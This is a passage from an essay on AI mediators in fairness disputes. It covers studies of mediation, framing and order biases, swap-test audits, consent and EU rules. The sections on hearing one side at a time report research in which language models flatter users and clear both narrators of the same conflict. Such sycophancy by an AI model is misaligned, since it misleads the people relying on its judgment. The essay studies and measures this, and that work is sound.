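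Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were 50 crowd workers, not professionals. After each message, the AI mediator used GPT-5-mini to rate the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walkout |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
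| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

Chance could easily have produced these differences (p = 0.53). An experiment would need about 340 disputes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the AI and the human mediators. The AI may well prevent some walkouts, but this experiment was too small to show it.

The effect on emotion is clearer. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated how much of each message expressed each emotion, on a scale from zero to one. The sellers' anger, fear and sadness together averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after. The average did not drop significantly after the human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5-mini would have stepped in. The ratings are rough. They agreed moderately with people's ratings of anger but hardly at all with their ratings of fear or sadness. They also cover only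 the moments around each intervention, so a seller whose ratings fell may still have walked out later.

The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The difference in how often they spoke was too small to explain this (7.1 times per dispute for the AI and 6.2 for the human mediators). The human mediators tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific terms.

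### Trading across issues

Two people can both gain from a trade when they care about different things. The table shows GPT-4o's points as the buyer and the human sellers' average points, rounded. It leaves out apologies because both sides can apologise.

| Issue | Points for the buyer | Points for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 39 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 16 |

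Suppose they first consider a partial refund, which gives each side half its points for that issue, with both reviews left up. They could both do better if the seller gave a full refund and the buyer took down their review. The buyer would lose 14 points and gain 28.5, and the seller would lose 19.5 and gain 30.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay | 42.5 | 35.5 | 78 |
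| Full refund, only the seller's review stays | 57 | 46 | 103 |
| Full refund, neither review stays | 73 | 30 | 103 |

The trade creates 25 points. Taking down the seller's review as well adds nothing to the total, because it only moves 16 points from the seller to the buyer, so a mediator that aims for the highest total has no reason to prefer one of the last two deals to the other. The buyer and seller could both welcome the trade and still disagree about what is fair. The buyer might argue that someone who received the wrong jersey shouldn't have to put up with a bad review too. The seller might reply that a full refund on a final sale is enough of a concession.

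Ana and Ben have had nothing to trade so far, because the schedule is their only issue. Suppose the contract must also say who clears the channel, which would lower Ana's payoff by 8 a season but Ben's by only 2, because he owns a digger. If they start from the (55, 30) compromise and each do half the work, they end up with (51, 29). If Ben did all of it, they would have (55, 28). In return, they could switch one season in twenty from Ana's favourite schedule, worth (100, 0), to the (40, 40) one. On average, the switch would lower Ana's payoff by 3 a season and raise Ben's by 2, leaving them with (52, 30). If they started from Ana's (70, 20), the same trade would give them (67, 20), compared with (66, 19) if they split the work. Both farmers do better with the trade than by splitting the work from either starting point, but it doesn't help them choose where to start.

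Hale and Gratch found some evidence that their AI helped people create value. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better the AI did on total points relative to the human mediators, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The effect was significant for the sellers' points but not for the buyers'. The analysis did not include disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none. Because a walkout counted as zero for both sides, some of the AI's advantage may have come from more settlements rather than better ones.

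The mediators, both human and AI, could also see how each side had divided its points. This information makes good trades much easier to find, and a mediator in a real dispute would have to ask for it. Some evidence suggests that an AI can do that well. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 38 students spent eight to ten minutes with either an AI system or a professional mediator, preparing for a dispute with two fictional roommates. The system's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error than the professionals'.

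That system's messages affirmed what the student had said almost twice as often as the professionals' did (36.6% compared with 18.9%), a weakness that matters more in disputes about fairness. Afterwards, its students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while the professionals' students rated them as less important. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI had made people less flexible. They then told the system to be less validating and to challenge vague answers, which cut affirmation to 16.8%. The study ended before any joint session, so it can't show whether either kind of preparation helps people settle.

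### Facts, interests and principles

The jersey scenario comes from a collection of disputes that Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) describe in *KODIS*. They gave each side a different version of events "to encourage a dispute over facts" and used the points to measure each side's interests. They did not give either side a fairness standard or ask which principle should decide the remedy.

Some participants had moral reasons anyway. One wanted to leave a bad review up because the other person was "a crook and will defraud others". Under the points system, a large enough refund makes up for removing such a review, but a person who is trying to warn other customers may not be willing to remove it for any amount.

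A small change would turn the scenario into a dispute about principle. Both sides could accept that the listing was ambiguous, and that the seller wrote it and the buyer misread it in good faith. They would then have to decide who should pay for an honest mistake, and checking the listing again wouldn't help.

Hale and Gratch think their AI mediator encouraged people to focus on interests, which earlier research suggests can move angry people off entrenched positions. This approach is sensible when anger is the obstacle, but Ana isn't angry, and she has a reason for her position. A mediator that answers every point she makes about fairness by asking what else she might accept is changing the subject.

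Proposed terms can also include a judgment about fairness that nobody has discussed. In both of the paper's examples of trade-off messages, the AI proposes a full refund if the buyer pays to return the jersey. If the seller did send the wrong one, many people would think the seller should pay for the return. Two examples are not enough to show a bias toward sellers, but a buyer pleased with the refund could easily agree to pay the postage without noticing that this settles part of the argument about fault.

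### Studies without a live AI mediator

Earlier studies by the same group had human disputants but no AI mediator. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded jersey disputes and rate how badly each one needed a mediator as it unfolded. The ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for disputes that ended in a walkout and 3.2 for those that settled. The researchers then showed 106 people a message from GPT-4 and one from a novice human mediator, and 71 of them thought GPT-4's was more effective. But these people were onlookers, and the disputants never saw the messages. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation. It found that language models did better than human annotators on 50 disputes that the researchers had created.

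In the group's second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes between people, and the researchers compared what the novices did with what GPT-4o would have done. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in a walkout, compared with 29% in the other half. Easy disputes could explain part of this gap, since a novice and a model will both stay quiet when people are getting along. But walkouts were also rarer when novices stepped in for the same reasons the model would have, which is harder to explain that way.

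Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) simulated disputants' reactions in *From Moderation to Mediation*. They collected 737 hostile Reddit threads, added a mediating message written by a language model, and had another model predict how the users would reply. The predicted replies were less toxic but almost as argumentative as before. The same could plausibly happen in real arguments, because people can become more polite without changing their minds. A language model also judged the quality of the mediation, using criteria that three people had checked.

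Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, had language models play every role in more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from China. The simulated parties settled 82% of the time by default. The rate fell to 29% when the researchers told one party to be competitive, and to 11% when they told all of them to be. The parties rated their satisfaction, and another model rated how far they had really agreed and how likely they were to go to court. These ratings matched legal experts' ratings fairly well on the risk of a lawsuit but poorly on satisfaction, where the experts often disagreed with one another.

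Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, also used simulated parties, in disputes based on 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation. They trained a mediator that settled 91% of its test cases, according to a model that judged whether each mediation was complete. But mediators sometimes reached what the paper calls a short-cut resolution, a superficial agreement that leaves some of the parties' claims unaddressed. To detect these agreements, they also measured how far each party's attitude had shifted, and this measure correlated well with the judgments of eight experienced human mediators.

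One of the 11 strategies in *ProMediConv* is deliberate ambiguity. In its example, the mediator tells someone that there is "no need to dwell on who's right or wrong" in a young couple's quarrel. That may be good advice for the couple, but in the farm dispute it would lead back to a statement that no engineer can carry out, even though both farmers can sign it.

### What a simulated party can stand in for

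Even the live jersey experiment used a simulated buyer. More than half of its unmediated disputes ended in a walkout, compared with about one in five in the original collection. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer partly because they needed more disputes that called for mediation. This was reasonable, but their walkout rates may depend a good deal on how GPT-4o behaves as a buyer. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

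Simulated disputants can behave very differently depending on the model that plays them. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had four models play both sides of the jersey dispute, 250 times each, with personalities and priorities matched to those of real participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked out, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of disputes. Anger followed a more uniform course in the simulated disputes than in the human ones, and the models sometimes bargained in ways that didn't fit their stated priorities. Newer models may imitate people better, but a mediator's success rate with one simulated population may still depend more on that population than on the mediator.

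A simulated Ana could act as if she held a conviction about fairness, whether or not she actually held one. A model told to believe in equal sacrifice could argue for (70, 20), apply the same rule when the farms were reversed, and reject offers that broke it. Stastny and colleagues trained fairness standards into much simpler agents, and that was enough to make cooperation fail.

But somebody has to decide how firmly the simulated Ana holds her view. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the settlement rate was 99% when every party was instructed to collaborate and 11% when every party was instructed to compete. If the simulated Ana gives way after three messages, that reflects her instructions, and a mediator can't learn from it whether a real farmer would give way, or whether she would resent the agreement for years.

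Simulated parties are still useful for testing the mediator's own behaviour. A developer could use them to check whether it detects that two parties are applying different rules, calculates each award correctly, or gives more to a party who exaggerates. The developer would need real people to find out whether parties will accept a compromise between their principles and keep to it.

### Testing a disagreement about fairness

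None of these mediation studies assigns different fairness standards to the parties or measures which standards they hold before mediation. The experiments by Stastny and colleagues did vary the standards, but they had no mediator or conversation.

Gächter and Riedl's quiz experiment would be a good starting point for a study that does both. Their students privately named a fair split before they bargained, and about half of the pairs had incompatible views. Researchers could randomly assign such pairs to an AI mediator that only suggests trades, one that also explains what each side's principle implies, a trained human mediator, or no mediator. They could count the settlements, then ask a week later whether each person still thought the split was fair. They could also have each pair divide a second budget without help, to see whether the two had agreed on a principle or only on one particular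 split.

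## Detecting and correcting favour toward one party's framing

A mediator can treat Ana and Ben with equal courtesy and still favour one of them through its framing, meaning the words, order, baseline and facts it uses to describe their dispute. Suppose an AI mediator writes this summary before it proposes a schedule:

> The new water could bring Ana's farm up to 100 and Ben's up to 50. The (40, 40) schedule would leave Ana 60 short of her maximum and Ben 10 short of his. If they ran Ana's favourite schedule in half the seasons, each would fall 30 short.

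It could also have written this one:

> Neither farm has this water now or can get it alone. The (40, 40) schedule would bring each farm 40. If they ran Ana's favourite schedule in half the seasons, Ana's gain would rise to 70 and Ben's would fall to 20.

All six sentences are true, and none mentions a fairness standard. But (70, 20) looks even-handed after the summary about giving things up, and (40, 40) does after the summary about gains. The mediator could therefore propose either schedule and seem to be following the facts.

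The summaries differ mainly in their baseline. One measures from the most water each farm could have had, and the other from no water. A schedule can also serve as a baseline. If the mediator treats (40, 40) as normal, Ana has to justify asking Ben to give up 20 so that she can have 30 more. If it treats (70, 20) as normal, Ben has to justify asking Ana to give up 30 so that he can have 20 more. A single word can set the baseline too. A mediator that calls (40, 40) "the equal schedule" has adopted Ben's meaning of "equal", since (70, 20) is equal in what each farm gives up.

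### Whose account comes first

Human mediators usually ask each party in turn to tell their story. *Disputants' Opening Statements and Persuasive Arguments in Mediation* (Garcia, 2019) describes the first storyteller as trying to look good and to show how the other person was wrong. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 sessions, the second person to speak simply denied or refuted the first person's story. Cobb and Rifkin took this to mean that one of the speakers often fails to establish a legitimate position of their own.

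Suppose Ana opens by saying that Ben expects her to sacrifice 60 while he sacrifices 10. Ben will probably answer that he isn't asking anyone to sacrifice anything, which keeps the discussion on sacrifice. His own point, that neither farm has any water yet, may never come up.

The figure of 24 in 30 comes from a footnote to an article mostly about the interviews. It describes how people replied and doesn't show that first speakers got better terms. People who speak second may also deny things because the first speaker has just accused them, which would happen under any mediator.

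A language model can read both accounts before it responds, so the second needn't start at a disadvantage, but order still affects many models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer it saw first on 21 of them (72%). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested models as judges of text in several languages, helps to distinguish favouritism from inconsistency. When the researchers swapped the order of two responses, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. In 15.0% they chose the first response in both orders, and in 4.2% they chose the second both times. Random inconsistency would have favoured both positions about equally, so most of that 15.0% seems to reflect a bias toward the first position. The bias was strongest in two small models.

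*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested something closer to mediation. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 model set-ups the facts and an argument for each side in 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed, from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They also varied the order of the parties, because a model that seems hard to persuade may just be going by the order of the arguments, or choosing at random. In other trials, they gave each model only one side's argument. Together, the results suggested that some models may have seemed hard to persuade because they couldn't tell stronger arguments from weaker ones.

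The order of documents doesn't always affect which one a model favours, though. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models read two documents that contradicted each other and often sided with one without saying so. They followed the second document 50% of the time in the original order and 52% after a swap. A developer therefore has to test for order effects in the particular model that will mediate.

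### Hearing one side at a time

An AI mediator that interviews the farmers separately hears one account at a time, and most research on sycophancy tests that situation. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, eight models said the writer was not in the wrong 42% of the time on average. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". In later work, Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with writers whom readers had blamed 51% of the time on average.

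Those models may just be more lenient than Reddit users. A better test is to give a model both sides' accounts of the same conflict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts. In one version, the narrator was the person readers had cleared of blame, and in the other, it was the person at fault. They tested each model through its API, the connection that developers use, and through the consumer app. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

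| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Chance explains little of this. When Klem and Peters put each conflict to the apps three times, 91.4% of the results were the same every time. However, clearing both people isn't always a contradiction, because sometimes nobody is to blame. The models also had to choose one of two verdicts without explaining it. Wang (2026) audited this kind of test in a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, and found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, sided with both narrators less often.

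If a mediator privately tells Ana that 70 is reasonable and tells Ben that 40 is, it makes a settlement harder, because Ben can get only 20 if Ana gets 70, but it doesn't favour either of them. Favouritism arises when the mediator combines the interviews. If Ana talked for an hour and Ben for ten minutes, most of the words and assumptions in the mediator's notes will be hers.

Models also tend to accept the assumptions in a question. Cheng and colleagues found that models did this in 90% of replies to requests for personal advice, compared with 60% for people. The habit may start early in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested a small open model, SmolLM3, at each stage of training. On posts where readers had blamed the writer, the model accepted the writer's framing 92.0% of the time before it was trained to act as an assistant and 92.3% at the end. Emotional reassurance rose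 from 14.4% to 52.7% over the same period. If other models are similar, training a mediator to flatter people less could leave it just as likely to adopt their framing.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers could use only about a third of the untrained model's answers. Rates like these also usually rely on another model to decide whether a reply accepted the framing. When Klem and Peters had two people check 100 replies, they saw accepted framing in 31% and 36% of them, while GPT-4o saw it in 53%. (Cheng and colleagues had found closer agreement in their own check.)

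### Who writes better, and who they are

Suttle and Lillis also measured how much the advocate's skill mattered. Four models of differing ability wrote the arguments, and each argued both sides of every case, so no advocate had better cases overall. The stronger advocate still won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The gap changed little when the researchers gave every advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This suggests that presentation mattered as well as content, although a better advocate may make better use of the same summary.

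Ana could get the same advantage by having a stronger chatbot write her statement. Using the same model as the mediator might also help her. In nine of twelve pairings in *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured text from their own model or a related one by 5 to 11 percentage points, though GPT-4o-mini favoured its own text and marked down text from an older GPT-4.

*SyPS* (2026) found that models' judgments can also shift when a user sounds confident or distressed, or asks for validation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models were more agreeable or noncommittal when replying to the person involved than when evaluating the same conduct independently.

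Irrelevant facts about the parties can also change a verdict. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, described two people with the same eye injury who each blamed the other. Six models treated them equally in all 200 runs. When Lee made one a surgeon and the other a painter, three models stayed almost perfectly even, but Gemini blamed the painter in 146 of 200 runs, Qwen in 171 and Grok in 193. Lee attributes this to the story the labels suggested, in which a swinging brush is a likely cause of an accident and a surgeon has steady hands.

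Labels can even change how a piece of evidence affects a model's advice. In another of Lee's disputes, a professor and a student each said that the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot but had no report. GPT-5.6 gave advice about protection to the student alone in 130 of 200 runs when the student had the report, but to both of them in 196 of 199 usable runs when the professor had it. Similarly, a mediator that knew Ana owned a large estate and Ben a smallholding might give a soil report more or less weight depending on who had sent it.

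A mediator can favour one party by choosing what counts as relevant, even if it avoids loaded labels. *Mediation with a focus on discursive positioning* reports the argument that a focus on reaching agreement gives some issues more attention than others. Suppose Ben has maintained the channel for ten years. A mediator looking for terms the parties will agree to might leave this out because no schedule can change it, even though Ben may think it is the best reason for him to get more than 20.

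### Predicting one farmer better than the other

Some mediators, such as the Habermas Machine, select drafts by predicting how each party would rank them. Tessler and colleagues warn in their follow-up paper that this is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Language models may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.

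Even random errors can favour the party whose preferences the model predicts more accurately. Suppose the mediator must choose between two drafts. The first is worth 58 to Ana and 28 to Ben, and the second is worth 52 to Ana and 32 to Ben, so Ana prefers the first and Ben the second. The model predicts Ana's preference correctly 95% of the time and Ben's 70% of the time, and its errors are independent.

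| What the model predicts | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both prefer (58, 28) | 28.5% |
| Both prefer (52, 32) | 3.5% |
| They disagree | 68.0% |

If the mediator tosses a coin whenever it predicts a disagreement, Ana's draft wins 62.5% of the time. This happens because the model wrongly predicts that Ben agrees with Ana much more often than it makes the opposite mistake, not because it tends to prefer Ana.

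### The model's own preference

A model may also favour one standard of fairness no matter who argues for it. There is little direct evidence on whether models do this with principles such as equal gains and equal loss. The closest evidence comes from Lee's disaster scenario, in which a model had to give the only sleeping bag to either someone with a stiff hand or someone with ringing ears. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the person with the stiff hand in all 200 runs. Grok 4.5 chose the person with ringing ears in 161. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to choose in 39 and chose the person with the stiff hand in the rest.

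Whoever picked the model therefore largely decided who got the sleeping bag. But nobody can divide a sleeping bag, and the models may have disagreed about which injury was more serious rather than about fairness. A developer could easily run the same experiment with the farms, and should do so before offering the mediator to people like Ana and Ben.

### Why a biased proposal needn't change anyone's mind

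Tessler and colleagues report that bias in the Habermas Machine's statements was not statistically related to how participants' beliefs changed, which might make favour toward one party's framing seem less worrying.

That is reassuring about people's beliefs, but a proposal can favour one party without changing anyone's view of what is fair. Suppose Ana would sign anything worth at least 50 to her, and Ben anything worth at least 25 to him. They would accept any agreement on the frontier from (50, 33.3) to (62.5, 25). Depending on which one the mediator proposes, Ana's outcome can vary by 12,500 euros and Ben's by about 8,300. A survey of their views on fairness before and after would find no change.

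Ana and Ben can see the mediator's suggestion and object to it, but the framing is harder to object to than the number. Ben may reply that 28 is too low without realising that the mediator has counted only what each farm gives up.

### Running a swap test

In a swap test, an auditor exchanges something that shouldn't affect the result, reruns the mediation and measures how far the proposal moves. For the farms, the auditor could make four exchanges:

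- **Order.** The mediator reads Ben's account before Ana's.
- **Names.** The farm that could gain 100 now belongs to "Ben", and the other farm to "Ana".
- **Roles.** The farmers trade farms but keep their principles, so the owner of the farm that could gain 100 now argues for equal gains.
- **Writing style.** One account is fluent and the other plain, with the same facts and arguments, and the auditor exchanges the styles.

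Combining these in every possible way gives 16 versions. Suppose the auditor runs each version 25 times, for 400 runs in all, and records what the mediator proposes for the farm that could gain 100, whatever its owner is called. Each row below uses invented results to compare half of the runs with the other half.

| Exchange | Average award | Average award after the exchange | Difference (95% interval) |
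|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 58 (owner first) | 52 (owner second) | 6 (4 to 8) |
| Writing style | 59 (owner fluent) | 51 (owner plain) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| Names | 55.5 (owner is "Ana") | 54.5 (owner is "Ben") | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Roles | 54.5 (owner argues for equal loss) | 55.5 (owner argues for equal gains) | −1 (−3 to 1) |

To read the table, the auditor needs to know how much the proposals vary when nothing changes. Suppose that repeated runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two averages of 200 runs then has a standard error of

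10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1,

so a 95% interval extends about 2 on either side. The effects of order and writing style are clearly real. Those of names and roles may be nothing.

A much smaller test could not have shown this. With one run in each order, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 14, more than twice the true effect of order. If an auditor tried the swap only once, going first might appear to hurt Ana or to double her advantage.

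Random variation and systematic favour also need different corrections. If the mediator averages ten runs with Ana's account first, the random part of its error shrinks from 10 to about 3, but Ana keeps the 3 that she gains, relative to the overall average, from going first. If it runs five in each order, that advantage cancels out. If the effects add up, a farmer in Ana's position who writes fluently and goes first gets 62 on average, and one who writes plainly and goes second gets 48. That is a difference of 14,000 euros on the same facts and principles.

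The auditor should also write each account in several ways. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 statements that express stereotypes. Asking the same question three times produced inconsistent answers 6.3% of the time, and asking it in three different wordings did so 10.5% of the time. With 200 responses per model, an audit that used a single prompt template missed the full benchmark's result by 10.63 percentage points on average, while one that spread the responses at random across many templates missed by 1.86. The study was about stereotypes, but an audit of a mediator could go wrong in the same way if it tested only one version of Ana's story, however thoroughly.

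Results can also differ between a chatbot's app and its API. In Klem and Peters's study, ChatGPT cleared both narrators more than twice as often in the app as through the API, while DeepSeek cleared both about half as often in the app. If Ana and Ben will use an app, the auditor should test the app.

### What swapping misses

If another mediator proposed (40, 40) in all 400 runs, every difference in the table would be zero. The mediator would pass despite having applied Ben's standard every time.

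To find such a preference, the auditor has to change facts that should affect the result. Earlier, a neighbour's offer gave Ana a fallback worth 20. That fallback raises her award from 40 to 52 under equal gains, and from 70 to 73 under equal loss. If the mediator moves its proposal from 40 to 52, it is almost certainly using equal gains, Ben's rule, whatever reasons it gives. The auditor could also leave out both farmers' arguments and see which standard the mediator uses.

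A consistent standard isn't necessarily a fault. Ana and Ben might be happy to use a mediator that always starts from equal gains, if they knew beforehand. But an auditor who reported only the swap results would not have warned Ana that the mediator does this.

Swaps also fail to detect framing that changes both parties' claims in the same way. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* (1997), Cobb analysed 30 community sessions, focusing on those in which someone told a story of violence. In 80% of those, the conversation turned a claim about rights into one about needs. Cobb argues that mediation has its own morality, which displaces any other that people bring to it. The same thing could happen in the farm dispute, though it is much less serious. If Ben says that he has an old right to the water, the mediator might write that he "needs a reliable supply", and it might write the same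 about Ana if she had the right. The swap would show no difference, even though the rewording hurts whichever farmer has a right to claim.

Live conversations are harder to swap than documents. If Ben spoke second and spent his time denying Ana's story, moving his words to the top of the transcript leaves them just as defensive. The auditor would need two accounts that Ana and Ben wrote before either had seen the other's. Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment has a similar limitation. The buyer was always an AI and the seller always a person, so nobody can tell whether their mediator treated buyers and sellers alike.

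### Remedies

The simplest way to handle an order effect is for the mediator to collect both accounts before showing either to anyone, analyse them in both orders, and average the results or flag a large difference. It can also evaluate the dispute as a case about two strangers before it replies to Ana or Ben. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* gives some reason to expect this to help, since the models' judgments shifted when they replied to the person involved.

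Each farmer should also approve the mediator's summary of their own case. The two summaries at the start of this section would work, as long as both appear. Ben could then see at once if a draft mentioned only what each farm gives up. Mediators can be accused of bias when they restate people's positions. *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias* analyses a session in which a party accused an experienced mediator of bias, for the first time in her career. Its list of possible triggers includes how she asked for each person's story and how she represented the disputants.

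Approval won't help much if Ben signs a weak summary because he can't think of a better one. The mediator could ask him more questions than it asks Ana, or rewrite both accounts in the same plain style. Ana might see the extra questions as taking sides. Human mediators have argued about something similar. In *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, Feer (1992) says that Rifkin, Millen and Cobb treat neutrality as a combination of impartiality and "equidistance" from the parties, and disputes that equidistance belongs in it. An AI mediator can use the swap test to help decide whether to ask the weaker writer extra questions. If they reduce the effect of writing style from 8 to nearly zero, the result depends less on who writes well, which seems a good reason to allow them.

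The mediator can also write parallel drafts, one from each farmer's framing. Suppose the draft based on what each farm gives up proposes (61, 26), and the one based on what each farm gains proposes (49, 34). The gap of 12 in Ana's award shows how much the proposal depends on the framing. If both drafts had proposed (55, 30), the farmers could worry less about the mediator's wording. Tessler and colleagues similarly recommend that candidate statements explore different framings and lean toward different perspectives. Parallel drafts are better at revealing the problem than solving it, though, because someone still has to choose between them, and averaging them would reward whichever farmer supplied the more one-sided framing.

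If the mediator predicts preferences, it should let Ana and Ben see and correct the predictions. In the earlier example, raising the accuracy for Ben from 70% to 95% would lower Ana's chance of getting her draft from 62.5% to 50%. Tessler and colleagues also suggest having the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure, and weigh several possible readings of a person's preferences instead of relying on one guess. Ben could misuse his corrections by ranking (58, 28) lower than he really does, but he is better placed than the model to know what he prefers, and Ana can make corrections too.

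Using several models helps only when their biases differ. A panel would have usefully revealed the disagreement about the sleeping bag. But in Lee's case of the surgeon and the painter, the models that departed from equal treatment almost all erred in the same direction. They blamed the painter in 512 runs and the surgeon in 11. A majority of a panel of Gemini, Grok and Qwen would usually have blamed the painter, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. A developer should run the swap test on the whole panel rather than assume the biases cancel.

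Human review has similar limits. People also accept the framing of a request for advice more often than not, and a reviewer who reads only the mediator's summary has nothing to compare it with. The reviewer should read what Ana and Ben wrote before seeing any summary or proposal. If there are two reviewers, one should start with Ben's account.

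## Getting consent to the method and handling impasse

If an audit finds that an AI mediator always starts from equal gains, the finding helps Ana only if she hears about it before she agrees to use that mediator. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators define self-determination as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. In the farm example, the choice of procedure alone can move Ana's award from 40 to 70, so agreeing to the process is a large part of agreeing to the outcome.

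Before either farmer describes the dispute, a short written agreement should answer five questions.

| Question | Terms Ana and Ben could agree to |
|---|---|
| Will the mediator only ask and calculate, or also propose? | It may propose one schedule, after both farmers have seen the calculations. |
| Which fairness standards will it calculate? | Equal gains, equal loss, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, plus any other that either farmer names. |
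| Who supplies it, and who pays? | A company with no ties to either farm. They split a fixed fee, whether or not they settle. |
| What may it do with private messages? | It may use them to ask better questions, but not to set its proposal. The supplier deletes them after 30 days. |
| How can a farmer object? | Either can ask for the reasons behind a proposal, have a person read the file, or leave. |

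The parties should also see the results of any swap test. If an institution runs the mediation, they can ask for its AI policy and negotiate terms for opting in or out, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke suggests for arbitration.

The fee matters even when it is small. In the jersey experiment, Hale and Gratch's human mediators lost their bonus if either side walked out. A mediator on those terms earns more by talking Ben into a bad deal than by letting him leave. A software company can have the same motive without charging per settlement, because it will want to advertise a high settlement rate. Under the Model Standards, a mediator must not undermine self-determination for reasons such as higher settlement rates.

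### What happens to private messages

The Model Standards forbid mediators from passing on what a party says in private, even indirectly, without that party's consent. Suppose Ana privately tells the mediator that she could accept 50, and the mediator then proposes (50, 33.3). The proposal gives Ben a good idea of her limit, even though the mediator hasn't repeated what she said.

*(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026) describes online platforms that automate this exchange. Each side submits a confidential figure, and an algorithm looks for an overlap. Suppose Ana enters 50 as the least she would accept, Ben enters 25, and the platform picks the midpoint of the overlap, which is (56.3, 29.2). Ana got 6.3 more than her minimum. If she knows the platform uses midpoints, she can work out that Ben would have let her have another 6.3, so his limit was 25. Knowing his limit matters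 if they are neighbours who share a water source and will bargain again, though it would hardly matter between strangers.

Messages can also leak through the supplier. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (2026), Ellen Kim warns that outside companies may keep confidential settlement proposals that people enter into commercial AI tools. Entering them can also accidentally waive attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer. She recommends agreeing on rules beforehand. Ana's and Ben's rules should also cover their own chatbots, because the mediator's supplier can't delete a file that Ben has pasted into his.

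### Helping people decide, or giving an opinion

Human mediators have long disagreed about whether they should give opinions. In the 1990s, the law professor Leonard Riskin distinguished facilitative mediators, who help the parties work out their own options, from evaluative ones, who also assess the case, for example by predicting what a court would do. The law professors Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love replied that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms, because an assessment usually favours one side, which compromises the mediator's neutrality. Defenders of evaluative mediation answer that many people hire a mediator because they want an informed opinion.

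That defence is weaker when the dispute is about fairness. An experienced mediator may know much more than the parties about what courts award, and a judge's ruling could show whether the mediator's prediction was right. But no court will rule on whether equal gains or equal loss is the correct principle, and a language model has no special knowledge of the answer. An AI mediator can reasonably question Ana's harvest figures or tell her that she has applied her own rule inconsistently. It should give a view on the principle itself only if both farmers ask for one.

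A mediator can start evaluating even though no one has decided that it should. Hale and Gratch told their human and AI mediators that they might step in if one side made "unreasonable demands" that the other couldn't possibly meet. In the farm dispute, a mediator would need a fairness standard to decide that 70 is unreasonable.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including some AI for courts and for alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means resolving disputes outside court. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for AI used in ADR to count as high-risk. The outcome must have legal effects for the parties, and the system's purpose must be to help an ADR body interpret the facts and the law and apply the law. An arbitrator's award generally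 meets the first condition. A voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation does not, so most AI mediators would fall outside the high-risk class.

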